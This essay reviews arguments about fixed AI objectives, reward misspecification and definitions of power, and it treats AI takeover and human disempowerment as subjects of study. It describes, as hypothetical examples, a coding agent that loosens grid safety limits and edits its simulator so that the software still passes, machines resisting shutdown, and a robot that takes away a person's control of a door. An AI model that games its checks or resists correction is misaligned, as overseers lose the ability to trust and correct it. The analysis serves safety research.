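In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) are most doubtful about Completeness, the requirement that an agent can compare any two outcomes. They ask how anyone would measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale, or happiness and justice. Being unable to compare two things is different from being indifferent between them. Someone indifferent between the walk and the breakfast should choose the breakfast once it includes better coffee, but someone who can't compare them may be no closer to a decision. They also note that Independence rules out the attitude to risk in Allais's lotteries. They admit that "dogma" is an unfair name for a hypothesis that led to many of the field's successes. They don't want to abandon reward, but they want designers to know that writing down a reward commits them to all five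 axioms.

Hamidi and Deacon go further and argue that Completeness fails for living things. Evolution produces both grass and grasshoppers, with neither ranked above the other, and an organism only has to survive well enough to reproduce, without maximising anything. But the absence of a ranking between species doesn't show that an individual grasshopper can't rank its own options. A machine also has to do something when two outcomes are incomparable. An incomplete goal lets the designer leave that choice to a person instead of settling it in advance with a number that nobody thinks is right.

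*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats reward as one of many languages for expressing goals. A reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences that the whole set of rewards implies. Other languages include logical formulas about the order of events, limits on averages, ranked objectives and short programs that compute rewards. Many of these can express goals that a Markov reward can't. Abel and Ho suggest that researchers have favoured Markov reward largely because it is easy to compute with, since Bellman's method works on it directly.

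Even that advantage is disputed. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) argues for eliminating the reward function, on the grounds that maximising reward makes solutions hard to interpret and that nobody knows how to break a problem as large as a Zelda video game into parts this way. This objection is about solving problems, so it would hold even if rewards could express every goal.

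Expressing an objective in a richer language doesn't make it any less fixed. A designer who writes a list of priorities or a logical formula can be just as wrong about what people want as one who writes a single reward.

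## The argument that fixed objectives are dangerous, 2014 to 2026

A designer who writes a bad objective usually notices and fixes it. Russell argues that this will stop working once machines are capable enough. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, made the case in a few paragraphs on the website Edge.org, and he expanded it in *Human Compatible* and *If We Succeed*. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

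1. People give machines fixed objectives, and the machines act to achieve them.
2. Outside artificial settings such as a Go board, people will almost never write down everything they care about, correctly weighted.
3. A machine that optimises an incomplete objective will often push whatever the objective leaves out to an extreme.
4. A capable enough machine will stop people from switching it off or changing its objective.
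5. Machines will become that capable.

If all this is right, people who keep building machines this way will eventually lose control of one whose objective harms them. Russell considers this "almost inevitable" under the standard model.

He doesn't think more careful designers would get the objective right. As Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) summarizes it, nobody can include and correctly weight every goal, exception and caveat, or even know what the right ones are. Economists have similarly concluded that contracts never cover everything that might happen. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, concludes that a wrong reward is a fundamental problem and not just poor engineering. Contracts between people still work, partly because people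 consider the consequences of doing things their community thinks are wrong. A courier on a bonus for speed knows not to drive on the pavement, even if the contract doesn't forbid it. A machine will consider such consequences only if somebody finds a way to make it do so.

The claim about extremes comes from the mathematics of optimisation. Russell wrote in 2014 that if a machine's objective depends on only some of the variables it controls, the machine will often set the rest to extreme values. A delivery van designed only to minimise travel time would tend to drive at top speed, even if that wasted fuel, made more noise and endangered pedestrians.

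On a slide in *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell (2019) summed up the reason for the claim about off switches: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." He expects machines to become capable enough for this to matter because the rewards for building them are so large. He estimates that AI able to do any job people can might give everyone on Earth a living standard that only the top eighth of Americans now exceed. He values the extra income at about $13.5 quadrillion in today's money.

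### King Midas

Russell's usual illustration is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. His food turned to gold too, because he took eating for granted and left it out of the wish.

AI researchers usually tell the version of the Midas story in which he starves. In Ovid's version, the god who granted the wish lets Midas wash off his golden touch in a river. Much of the disagreement about Russell's argument is over whether people could withdraw a bad objective, since it does far less harm if they can. Russell jokes that the third wish people ask of a genie is always to undo the first two, and he worries that with a powerful machine there may be no third wish. In an article from the Future of Life Institute, he attributes the risk to the "unpredictability and potential irreversibility" of deploying an optimiser more intelligent than the people who chose its objective.

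### A definition made for people

Russell believes the mistake in the standard model was to apply to machines a definition of intelligence that is reasonable for people. People who achieve their objectives get what they want, but whether anyone benefits when a machine achieves its objectives depends on how well those objectives match what people want. The definition leaves this out, so a machine that efficiently granted King Midas's wish would count as highly intelligent even though it turned his dinner into gold.

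In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell explains the difference by saying that people are entitled to pursue their own objectives and machines are not. In 2022 he added that people are irrational to deploy a machine with a fixed objective if there is a significant possibility that the objective diverges from their own. This claim is too strong as stated. A driver is sensible to use a navigation system even though its objective certainly diverges from the driver's, because the worst likely result is a dull journey.

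Suppose a machine is worth 100 to its owner if its objective is right, and there is a 5% chance that the objective is wrong. If the owner of a machine with a wrong objective loses 50 before switching it off, deploying the machine has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 50 = 92.5. If the owner can't switch it off and loses 10,000, the expected value is 95 − 500 = −405. Russell's conclusion therefore depends on a chance of very large harm, not just on a wrong objective.

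### Feeds that maximise clicks

Russell's main example of harm from an existing system is the social media feed. He says that algorithms designed to maximise clicks learn to manipulate people into becoming more predictable, as well as learning what they like, because predictable people are easier to get clicks from. In *Human Compatible* he adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and suggests that the algorithms may therefore be contributing to polarisation.

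Suppose a user sees one post a day and clicks on moderate posts half the time. The user clicks on extreme posts only 30% of the time for the first ten days, but then acquires a taste for them and clicks 80% of the time. Over 100 days, moderate posts bring 50 clicks and extreme posts bring 3 + 72 = 75. A feed that maximises the chance of the next click will show moderate posts, while one that maximises clicks over the whole period will show extreme ones. Russell's claim therefore requires feeds that optimise over long periods. A feed that optimises only for the next click may still change people, but its objective does not reward it for doing so.

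Several experiments bear on parts of this:

- Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and level of polarisation did not change significantly.
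- Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. The ranking amplified angry posts and posts hostile to the other side. Users did not prefer the political posts that it selected for them.
- Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to show 1,256 users of X more or less hostile political content for ten days. This moved their feelings towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

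The Twitter study is good evidence that engagement is a poor proxy for what users want. The experiment on X shows that the order of posts can change attitudes, though the change over ten days was small. The Facebook and Instagram result counts against a large, quickly reversible effect. However, three months without the algorithm might not undo years with it, and the participants' friends were still using it. None of these studies tested whether a feed had learned to show posts that get fewer clicks now but make people more predictable later. That is the part of Russell's claim that would count as manipulation, and it is still a hypothesis.

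### Leaving something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when an incomplete objective does serious harm. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world and wants more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. A robot's objective includes only some of these features, and the robot changes the world step by step to raise its score.

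One of their examples is a feed whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being. The overall value is the sum of the four, and users' limited attention means that the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. The designers include only revenue and quality in the objective, because well-being is extremely hard to measure. With an invented starting point, the robot might proceed like this:

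| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Robot's score | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the robot does what its designers hoped, and both its score and the overall value rise. After the midway point, its score keeps rising while the overall value falls. The last step raises the score by 0.14 and lowers the overall value by almost 2.

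The damage stops there because diversity and well-being can't go below zero in this example. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the damage can be arbitrarily large if the omitted features can fall far enough and every trade-off eventually does more harm than good. This usually happens because of diminishing returns, as when a feed already full of advertisements adds one more. The result holds whichever features the designers include, as long as they leave at least one out.

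An incomplete objective isn't necessarily harmful. If a unit of revenue were always worth twice the diversity it displaced, a robot that maximised revenue alone would do more good than harm. But diminishing returns are common enough that Russell's premise about extremes is plausible for many real objectives.

### How much a safe objective must contain

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain before a very capable agent can safely pursue it. In their model, the true reward, r*, gives every outcome a score from −1 to 1 that reflects the designer's preferences. An outcome is a whole course of events, such as every message and test result that a coding agent will ever see. The designer can't write r* down, so the agent gets a proxy reward, r̂, which may come from handwritten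 code or from people's choices between examples. The agent then learns how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

Both rewards are consequentialist, meaning they score outcomes rather than how the agent achieves them. Such objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. The alternative is to score actions directly, as when a system learns to imitate people.

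Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorant agent. One knows nothing about the world or about what people want. A robot run by an untrained neural network, for instance, will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The other knows the world very well but maximises an arbitrary reward, so it might competently bring about a state that nobody wants. The best expected result from the first agent is the contemporary value, V₀. The best from the second is the primordial value, V̄, which they expect to be much lower. They place a safety threshold, V†, between the two and call anything below it catastrophic.

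This is a relative standard. If the threshold is just below V₀, an agent can cause a "catastrophe" by doing slightly worse than the robot on the floor. Lowering the threshold makes the word fit better, but it also reduces how much information the theorem requires.

Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the software passes safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, and then edits the simulator so that the software still passes. These changes reduce outages but create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

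### The theorem and its toy case

Theorem 1 gives the minimum information in any proxy that keeps the agent's expected result at or above the threshold:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D

- I(r*; r̂) is the number of bits of information that the proxy contains about the true reward. The designer has to convey at least this many bits, whether through code, examples or written principles.
- p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. The attainability of an outcome is the best chance that a fully informed agent has of bringing it about, averaged over the environments it might face.
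- D measures how far the threshold is above a baseline q, which is V̄ plus half the standard deviation of the true reward when an agent optimises an unrelated objective. It equals V† log₂(V†/q) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − q)).

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent of one another, and that whether people like an outcome is unrelated to whether it is attainable.

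In the paper's toy case, every outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. Suppose one outcome in 100 is safe and one in 1,000 is attainable. If the outcomes are sorted at random into 1,000 groups and one group is drawn at random to be the attainable outcomes, the agent will choose whichever outcome in that group the proxy ranks highest.

The designer must choose the ranking before the draw. For the agent to be safe half the time, the proxy must rank a safe outcome first in about half the groups. A ranking made without knowledge of r* would do this in 1% of groups. Getting from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits per group, or about 2,330 bits in total. Marklund and colleagues compare the ranking to a contingency plan, which must list enough safe outcomes that at least one turns out to be possible.

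Random behaviour is safer than this in the toy case only because the case assumes that a larger share of policies than of outcomes is safe. The example of the falling robot makes that assumption plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

### Putting numbers into the bound

The numbers in this table are illustrative and do not come from the paper. The threshold stays at 0.5 and the baseline at 0.01, and only the attainability changes.

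| Highest attainability | Minimum information | Equivalent amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,330 bits | 291 bytes |
| 1 in a million | 2.3 million bits | under 300 kilobytes |
| 1 in a trillion | 2.3 trillion bits | about 290 gigabytes |

A short novel takes up about 300 kilobytes. Someone who says which of two options they prefer conveys at most one bit, so 2.3 million such answers might be enough, and a large company could collect them. The bottom row would take almost 300 answers from every person on Earth.

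Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far higher. They suggest that specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the bound depends on how much information it takes to pick out some safe outcome, which can be much less than it takes to describe that outcome in full. If one outcome in 100 is safe, picking one out takes about 7 bits, however long each description is. It takes terabytes only if safe outcomes are extremely rare, which is possible because most terabyte-long strings are gibberish. Nobody has measured how rare or how attainable safe outcomes are, and the paper's conclusion that a safe objective is impractical depends on both.

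### When similar outcomes have similar value

The conclusion also depends heavily on the assumption that rewards are independent. Under this assumption, the agent can't infer anything about a blackout on Tuesday from learning that one on Monday is bad, so the designer has to deal with every outcome separately. Real preferences about different outcomes are related, so a phrase as short as "no blackouts" can cover a vast number of them.

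Theorem 2 partly relaxes the assumption by grouping outcomes into cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same reward, and the rewards of different cells are independent. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the chance that a capable agent can reach at least one outcome in the cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that this change would make little difference, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case they consider, either every outcome in a cell is attainable or none is, so a cell is exactly as hard to reach as a single outcome.

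Suppose instead that a cell contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is then about 63%, and the bound drops from 2.3 million bits to fewer than 4. This assumption seems more realistic for a cell such as "the grid runs normally all year". The agent could probably keep the grid running normally for a year, even though it almost certainly could not reproduce one particular year's logs exactly. Marklund and colleagues call their own assumption extreme and leave a fuller treatment to future work.

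### A little optimisation can help

Even a poor proxy can be useful if the agent doesn't pursue it too hard. Marklund and colleagues prove this for an agent that starts from harmless behaviour and is penalised for moving away from it. A number λ sets how much the proxy reward counts relative to the penalty. The agent then chooses each policy with a probability proportional to that policy's starting probability times e^(λ × proxy reward).

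In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 equally likely policies do nothing and score 0 on both the proxy and the true reward. Another 99 are useful and score 1 on both. The last is a disaster that scores 2 on the proxy but −10 on the true reward.

| λ | Chance of a useful policy | Chance of disaster | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.09 |
| 1 | 22.9% | 0.6% | 0.17 |
| 2 | 43.4% | 3.2% | 0.11 |
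| 3 | 60.4% | 12.3% | −0.62 |
| No limit | 0% | 100% | −10 |

Mild optimisation almost doubles the average, because it mostly shifts the agent from useless policies to useful ones, but stronger optimisation leads to the disaster. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. They prove that however few bits the designer can convey, some proxy and some value of λ beat the best uninformed behaviour, if the harmless starting policies are not all equally good in practice.

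The theorem doesn't give that value of λ. At λ = 2 the agent is still doing better than it did at the start, so a designer who judged only by results so far might optimise a little further. AI developers already limit optimisation in similar ways, by keeping a language model close to its original version or stopping training early. These limits also reduce how useful the system can be.

### Correcting the objective

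The most common reply to Russell is that people can correct an objective when it goes wrong. Marklund and colleagues accept that most known cases of machines exploiting a bad reward have been harmless, and that designers can usually patch the reward. They are concerned that nobody can list all the possible failures in advance. But this concern, like Theorem 1, applies to a reward that the designer specifies once, before the agent has learned about its environment.

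Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can do well with a series of incomplete objectives. At regular intervals, the person checks the state of the world and gives the robot a new objective containing the features that matter most at that point. In the feed example, the designers would stop the robot at the midway stage, when the four features are equally valuable and the overall value is at its highest. The proof works only if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with how often the person checks, and doesn't interfere when the person changes the objective.

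Russell expects capable machines to break the last of these requirements, and researchers have tried to settle whether he is right by proving theorems about power-seeking. The model also assumes that the person can see every feature they care about, including those missing from the objective. This assumption already fails for feeds, where companies can change the ranking formula whenever they like but will not correct a harm to well-being that they can't measure. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the agent should keep learning what people want by asking them and observing their reactions, which Russell builds into the machine with his assistance games.

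### Guardrails

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who debated the subject with Russell in 2019, thinks engineers can build safeguards into the objective. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a machine that predicts the results of its possible actions and chooses the actions that best meet its objective. Part of the objective is hard-wired, so the machine can't change it by learning. LeCun later called this objective-driven AI and described some of the hard-wired parts as guardrails, comparing them to instincts in animals and laws for people. For example, a household robot's objective could reward fetching the coffee and penalize hurting anyone or blocking its off switch.

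This design keeps the fixed objective, so critics can still object that designers will leave something out. A guardrail against hurting people might not stop the coding agent from loosening the grid's safety limits, because loosening them hurts nobody until the blackout happens.

But guardrails can do more than add items to a list of goals. Theorem 1 covers only objectives that score outcomes, so it doesn't apply to a rule such as "never edit the simulator", which forbids an action whatever its results. A broad guardrail could also protect things the designers never thought of. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a robot leaves every unmentioned feature as it was, and its objective values the others correctly, then any rise in its score is a real gain for the person. They add that this is hard to do when the unmentioned features are numerous and unknown. LeCun expects engineers to make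 guardrails reliable gradually, as they did with jet engines, but that will work only if the early failures are small enough to learn from.

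## The 2022 definition of power and earlier ones

In *If We Succeed*, Russell defines power under the standard model as "the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others". Whether people can correct a machine's objective depends on who has this power when they and the machine disagree. Russell thinks Turing predicted that machines would take control because intelligence gives people power over the world and other species, and people are going to build machines more intelligent than themselves. People would then have to keep power, forever, over things far more powerful than they are.

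"Power" has different senses in the argument and the definition. Power over other species is a relation between those who have it and those subject to it. The definition concerns an agent and its results, and other agents matter only as possible obstacles. Two neighbours with their own boilers can each keep warm whatever the other does, so both have power in Russell's sense, though neither has power over the other. People and machines could be in the same position unless their objectives conflict, as when one needs a door open and the other needs it shut. A more powerful machine therefore threatens people's power only if its objective, or the way it pursues that objective, interferes with theirs. Russell argues separately that fixed objectives will make this happen.

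### Will, effects and resistance

In *The Grammar of Social Power*, Abizadeh (2023) finds both senses of power in books by Thomas Hobbes. In 1640 Hobbes described power as the excess of one man's power over another's, since equal powers cancel out. In 1651 he described it as a person's means of obtaining some future good.

Russell's wording is closest to the German sociologist Max Weber's. In the translation quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power*, Weber defines power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". The translation in *Studying Power* (Who Rules America?) has "even against the resistance of others", which makes it clearer that nobody has to resist. Because Weber defines power as a probability, it comes in degrees, whereas Russell's definition, read literally, requires success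 whatever others do.

In *The Forms of Power* (1938), the philosopher Bertrand Russell defined power as "the production of intended effects", a definition that doesn't mention other people. If two people want similar things, and one achieves everything the other does and more, that person has more power. But if two artists both want to paint well and get rich, and one only paints well while the other only gets rich, Russell saw no way to tell which has more power. The 2022 definition has the same difficulty, because different agents' utilities have no common scale.

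In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl defined power as a relation between people: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and commanding drivers to keep to the right. He has no power over them even if they all comply, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman has power over drivers when he makes them turn off their usual route.

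Dahl measured the amount of power as a difference between two probabilities. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a student will read a certain book over the holidays, and a polite request from the teacher leaves it at 1%. The teacher's power, using requests alone, is zero. If a threat to fail the student raises the chance to 99%, the teacher's power by that means is

0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98

The number can be negative, as in Dahl's example of a son who would have stayed at home but goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn. *Misinterpreting Dahl on Power* (2015) points out that the concept implies nothing about B's preferences and isn't zero-sum, so a teacher who wins over a willing student exercises power as much as one who threatens a reluctant one.

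Dahl could not find a single scale for power either. For example, he could make ten students come to an examination on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could keep about half the students who parked near his office from staying past the time limit. He thought it arbitrary to call either him or the police more powerful unless there was a way to compare the two kinds of response.

### Power and luck

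In 1980 the political theorist Brian Barry divided success into luck and decisiveness. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) quotes his definitions. Luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness is how much trying increases that probability. If a village has a 60% chance of getting a bypass without lobbying and a 75% chance with it, its luck is 0.60 and its decisiveness is 0.15.

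For Barry, an actor has more power the more opposition it can overcome, so its power depends on how decisive it would be if others wanted different things. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier but not more powerful.

Keith Dowding, another political scientist, turned this into the closest earlier match to Russell's definition. He defined power as the probability of getting what you want, if you act, across all possible worlds that differ from the actual one only in what everyone else prefers. Both definitions depend on what would happen if others had different objectives. But Dowding's gives a probability, so an actor who would succeed in nine cases out of ten has a good deal of power. Under a strict reading of "regardless" in Russell's definition, that actor lacks the ability because it would fail in the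 tenth case.

Selck and Steunenberg (2004), in *Between Power and Luck*, applied the distinction to the European Parliament. They compared what the Parliament wanted with what it got, and asked whether any match came from its own power or from having views similar to those of other EU bodies. They found that the Parliament had been rather influential under co-decision, one of the EU's procedures for making laws.

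Abizadeh argues that Weber and many later writers confused power over others with power despite resistance. A smuggler who slips past the border guards succeeds despite their resistance, but doesn't get them to do anything. A conductor has power over an orchestra that is glad to follow. Abizadeh adds that much social power depends on help, and defines social power as the capacity to bring about outcomes with the assistance of some agents and despite the resistance of others, where either group may be empty. Kolodny (2023), in *Partners and Patients*, replies that this makes all power social, and proposes a definition that doesn't mention resistance. Russell's definition covers power despite resistance but leaves out assistance.

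### What "regardless" requires

Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, complains that most definitions of power are circular, because an "ability" to do something is just the power to do it. Russell's wording is open to the same complaint. One way to avoid it is to list the policies available to an agent and calculate the best result it can be sure of:

guaranteed value = max over π of [ min over σ of U(π, σ) ]

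Here π is one of the agent's policies, σ is one way the others might behave, and U is the agent's utility when the two are combined. Each policy has a worst result that others could cause. The agent's guaranteed value is the best of these worst results, which game theorists call the maximin value. To apply the formula, someone first has to decide which policies are available to the agent.

The order of "max" and "min" matters, as the game of matching pennies shows. Two players each hide a coin, heads or tails up, and then reveal it. The first player gets 1 if the coins match and 0 if they don't. In the original order, the formula gives 0, because the first player has to choose without seeing the other coin, and neither heads nor tails wins against both of the second player's options. If we swap "max" and "min", it gives 1, because the first player can then match a known move.

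Russell's "regardless" should have the stricter meaning, since an agent usually has to act before it knows what others will do. The first player can raise the guaranteed expected value from 0 to 0.5 by tossing the coin, which wins half the time on average whatever the opponent does. Russell credits the French mathematician Montmort with noticing, in the early eighteenth century, that a rational player may have to act randomly to avoid being second-guessed. Peeking at the opponent's coin raises the guarantee to 1, so an agent can gain power in Russell's sense by watching others, without becoming any stronger.

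The formula also needs a limit on what others might do. If they might do anything, almost everyone is powerless, because enough people acting together could stop nearly anybody from doing nearly anything. Others' objectives would also be irrelevant, since every action would already be included. A sensible calculation has to restrict others to what they are able to do, and perhaps to what some plausible objective would lead them to do. The result then depends on those limits, just as whether a cheap lock guarantees privacy depends on whether the locksmith is counted along with the curious neighbour.

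Assistance needs similar treatment. A general whom no soldier obeys has only one person's strength, so if the soldiers count as "others" who might do anything, the general has hardly any guaranteed value. Computer scientists can avoid this by specifying who is acting together. Alternating-time temporal logic, which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced in 1997, has formulas for what a coalition can enforce. A formula can state, for example, that agents *a* and *b* have a strategy that makes a condition true whatever everyone else does, and a program can check whether this holds in a model of a system. In matching pennies, the two players can enforce a match together but not alone.

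### A robot and a door

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route through a door, which is worth 10 if a person leaves the door open and 0 if they don't. A long route is worth 6 either way. The robot can also fix the door open before taking the short route, which is worth 9 because fixing the door takes some time.

| Plan | Person would leave the door open | Person would shut it | Guaranteed value |
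|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Long route | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Fix the door open, then short route | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The last option raises the robot's guaranteed value from 6 to 9, so the robot has more power in Russell's sense.

A robot built on the standard model maximises expected value, not guaranteed value, so this doesn't yet show that it will use the option. If the chance of an open door is *p*, the short route is worth 10*p* on average. Fixing the door is better when 10*p* is less than 9, so when *p* is below 0.9. At 80% the short route is worth 8, and the robot should fix the door. At 95% it is worth 9.5, and the robot should leave the door alone, even though fixing it would guarantee a higher value.

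Russell predicts that machines will take "preemptive steps" to make sure they achieve their objectives. In this example, whether the robot does so depends on how likely interference is and how much the step reduces the plan's value. If fixing the door took so long that the plan was worth only 5, the long route would always be better. The calculation assumes that the person can't free the door again before the robot gets there.

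The person used to be able to stop the robot from coming through the door, and now can't. Suppose they sometimes want to keep it out while a baby sleeps, and that doing so is worth 1 to them. Their guaranteed value from this was 1 when they could shut the door, and it is now 0. The robot has no aim of harming the baby, but its objective doesn't account for what the person wants, and the person's control over the door interferes with achieving that objective.

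The robot could have gained without making the person worse off. If it had a key to go through and lock the door behind it, it might also get 9 either way. A person who only wanted to keep the cat in would then lose nothing, though one with a sleeping baby would be no better off. If the robot and the person agreed to leave the door open at certain times, together they could guarantee the robot 10, more than it can guarantee alone.

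Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, argues similarly about AI in general that showing AI systems will gain power isn't enough to show that people will lose it. He distinguishes three ways people could lose power: domination, where AI systems get illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, where they take away people's ability to build good lives; and disenfranchisement, where humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops. He concludes that the most radical kinds of human disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting AI to become that powerful is speculative.

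### Wanting what will happen anyway

Under Russell's definition, no agent could be more powerful than one that wants only for the sun to rise, because it will get what it wants whatever anyone does. A prisoner could likewise gain power by learning to want only what is already in the cell.

Dahl and Barry avoid this result by asking what difference an actor makes. Gilabert's *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* also avoids it, by defining power as the extent to which an agent can voluntarily determine whether an outcome occurs. The agent waiting for sunrise can't determine whether the sun rises. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) similarly requires a measure of power to track "steering, not luck", meaning the ability to change outcomes, not how good the available outcomes already are.

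Another solution is to measure an agent's power over many goals, including goals it doesn't have. Take two opposite goals, having a light on and having it off, and give each a value of 1 if the agent can guarantee it:

| Who controls the light | Guarantee for "on" | Guarantee for "off" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nobody, because it is always on | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Somebody else | 0 | 0 | 0 |

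If we count only its own goal, an agent that happens to want the light on scores 1 in each of the first two rows. Averaging over goals distinguishes the two rows. But an agent that controls nothing still averages 0.5, so the measure includes some luck. Removing it would require subtracting the score the agent would have got without acting.

Several AI researchers define power as the ability to achieve many different goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis by Alexander Turner, takes the best value an agent can achieve for each of a range of goals and averages the results. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) measures human power by people's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals.

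Averaging over goals requires someone to choose the goals and their weights. Turner accepts that his measure is sensitive to this choice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* rejects such averaging for its own setting, because the person it considers has one utility function. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) starts from a comparison that needs no weights: an agent is in a more powerful position if it can bring about a larger set of lotteries. But this leaves many pairs of positions unranked, the same problem Bertrand Russell had in comparing his two artists.

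Averaging over goals can also hide how well a particular machine can achieve its own objective. A computer worm that can copy itself whatever anyone does, but can do nothing else, has little power on average across a wide range of goals. But if its objective is to copy itself, it has a great deal of power in Russell's sense, and that power matters to anyone trying to remove it.

### Getting one's way without a contest

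In some other cases where success, ability and luck differ, guaranteed value is a better measure of power than the difference an actor makes. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, discusses a farmer with a machine that makes rain on dry days. Today it rains anyway, so she leaves the machine idle. If we subtract what would have happened without her, as Dahl does with the student, she makes no difference today. But she was sure of getting rain, whereas a neighbouring farmer without a machine was lucky. Guaranteed value distinguishes the two farmers, even though both got the same rain.

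Guaranteed value measures power less well when an agent gets its way because of how others expect it to react. Abizadeh describes a corporation that will leave the country if taxes rise. The government knows this and keeps taxes low without being asked. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the corporation's yearly profits are 10 under low taxes, 4 if it stays and pays high taxes, and 7 if it moves. Its guaranteed value is only 7 because the government could raise taxes, but it actually gets 10 every year.

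Dowding calls capitalists in this position "systematically lucky", because they get what they want without having to act. Lukes and Haglund object that capitalists constrain politicians just by carrying on their business, and that chance can't explain why outcomes match capitalists' interests for decades. They add that countries with a social democratic history, such as those in Scandinavia, distribute income and power differently, so the arrangement is a political choice.

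Abizadeh also treats such cases as power. By his test, someone has the power to obtain an outcome when it would come about if they favoured it. A mafia godfather passes, because his henchmen guess his wishes and carry them out before he gives an order. But the henchmen could refuse, so under a strict reading of "regardless" he can guarantee very little. Measuring his power over many goals doesn't help, because the henchmen could refuse to serve any of them. The calculation needs a realistic account of what the henchmen would do. If we assume that they will go on fearing him, his guaranteed value is high.

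### Changing what others want

Russell's word "regardless" suggests that others' objectives are obstacles to overcome, but an agent that can change those objectives doesn't need to overcome them. Steven Lukes, a sociologist, considers changing others' objectives a separate form of power, alongside winning open disputes and controlling which disputes arise. He and Haglund cite the campaign to repeal the US estate tax as an example. Its supporters often presented repeal as a way to help small farmers, but the very rich stood to gain by far the most. Critics can reply that this form of power is hard to identify, because an observer has to claim to know people's interests better than they do.

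Persuasion can raise guaranteed value if the calculation uses a realistic model of how people respond. If the calculation assumes that others might do anything, persuasion adds nothing, because the worst case is always that nobody listens.

Suppose the robot has fixed the door open and then convinces the person that they want it open. Strangely, by Russell's definition, the person has regained the power they lost, because they are again sure of getting what they want. Measuring power over both goals corrects this. The person could once guarantee either an open door or a shut one, for an average of 1, and can now guarantee only an open one, for an average of 0.5.

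But suppose the robot leaves the door free to move and only talks the person into never shutting it. The person can still bring about either outcome, so even a measure over many goals shows no loss of power. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, deals with this case by defining a kind of disempowerment that "concerns outcomes, not capacities". The definition covers people whose perception of reality, value judgements or actions an assistant has distorted, even if their abilities are intact. In one example, a conversation pressures a user, without the user realising it, into believing that economic needs should override environmental protection, or the reverse.

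In the same essay, Russell recognises the danger that a machine meant to satisfy people's preferences might gradually change those preferences to make them easier to satisfy, much as propaganda makes people comply with those already in power. He raises this as an open problem for the machines he wants to build instead of standard-model ones.

### Intelligence without access

The first step of Russell's argument is that intelligence gives people power. In the standard model, intelligence means choosing well among the available actions, but power also depends on which actions are available. *Modus vivendi, Toleration and Power* gives the example of a pilot who knows how to fly an airliner but has no airworthy plane. Similarly, the delivery robot could instantly work out that fixing the door is its best plan, but without an arm its guaranteed value would still be 6.

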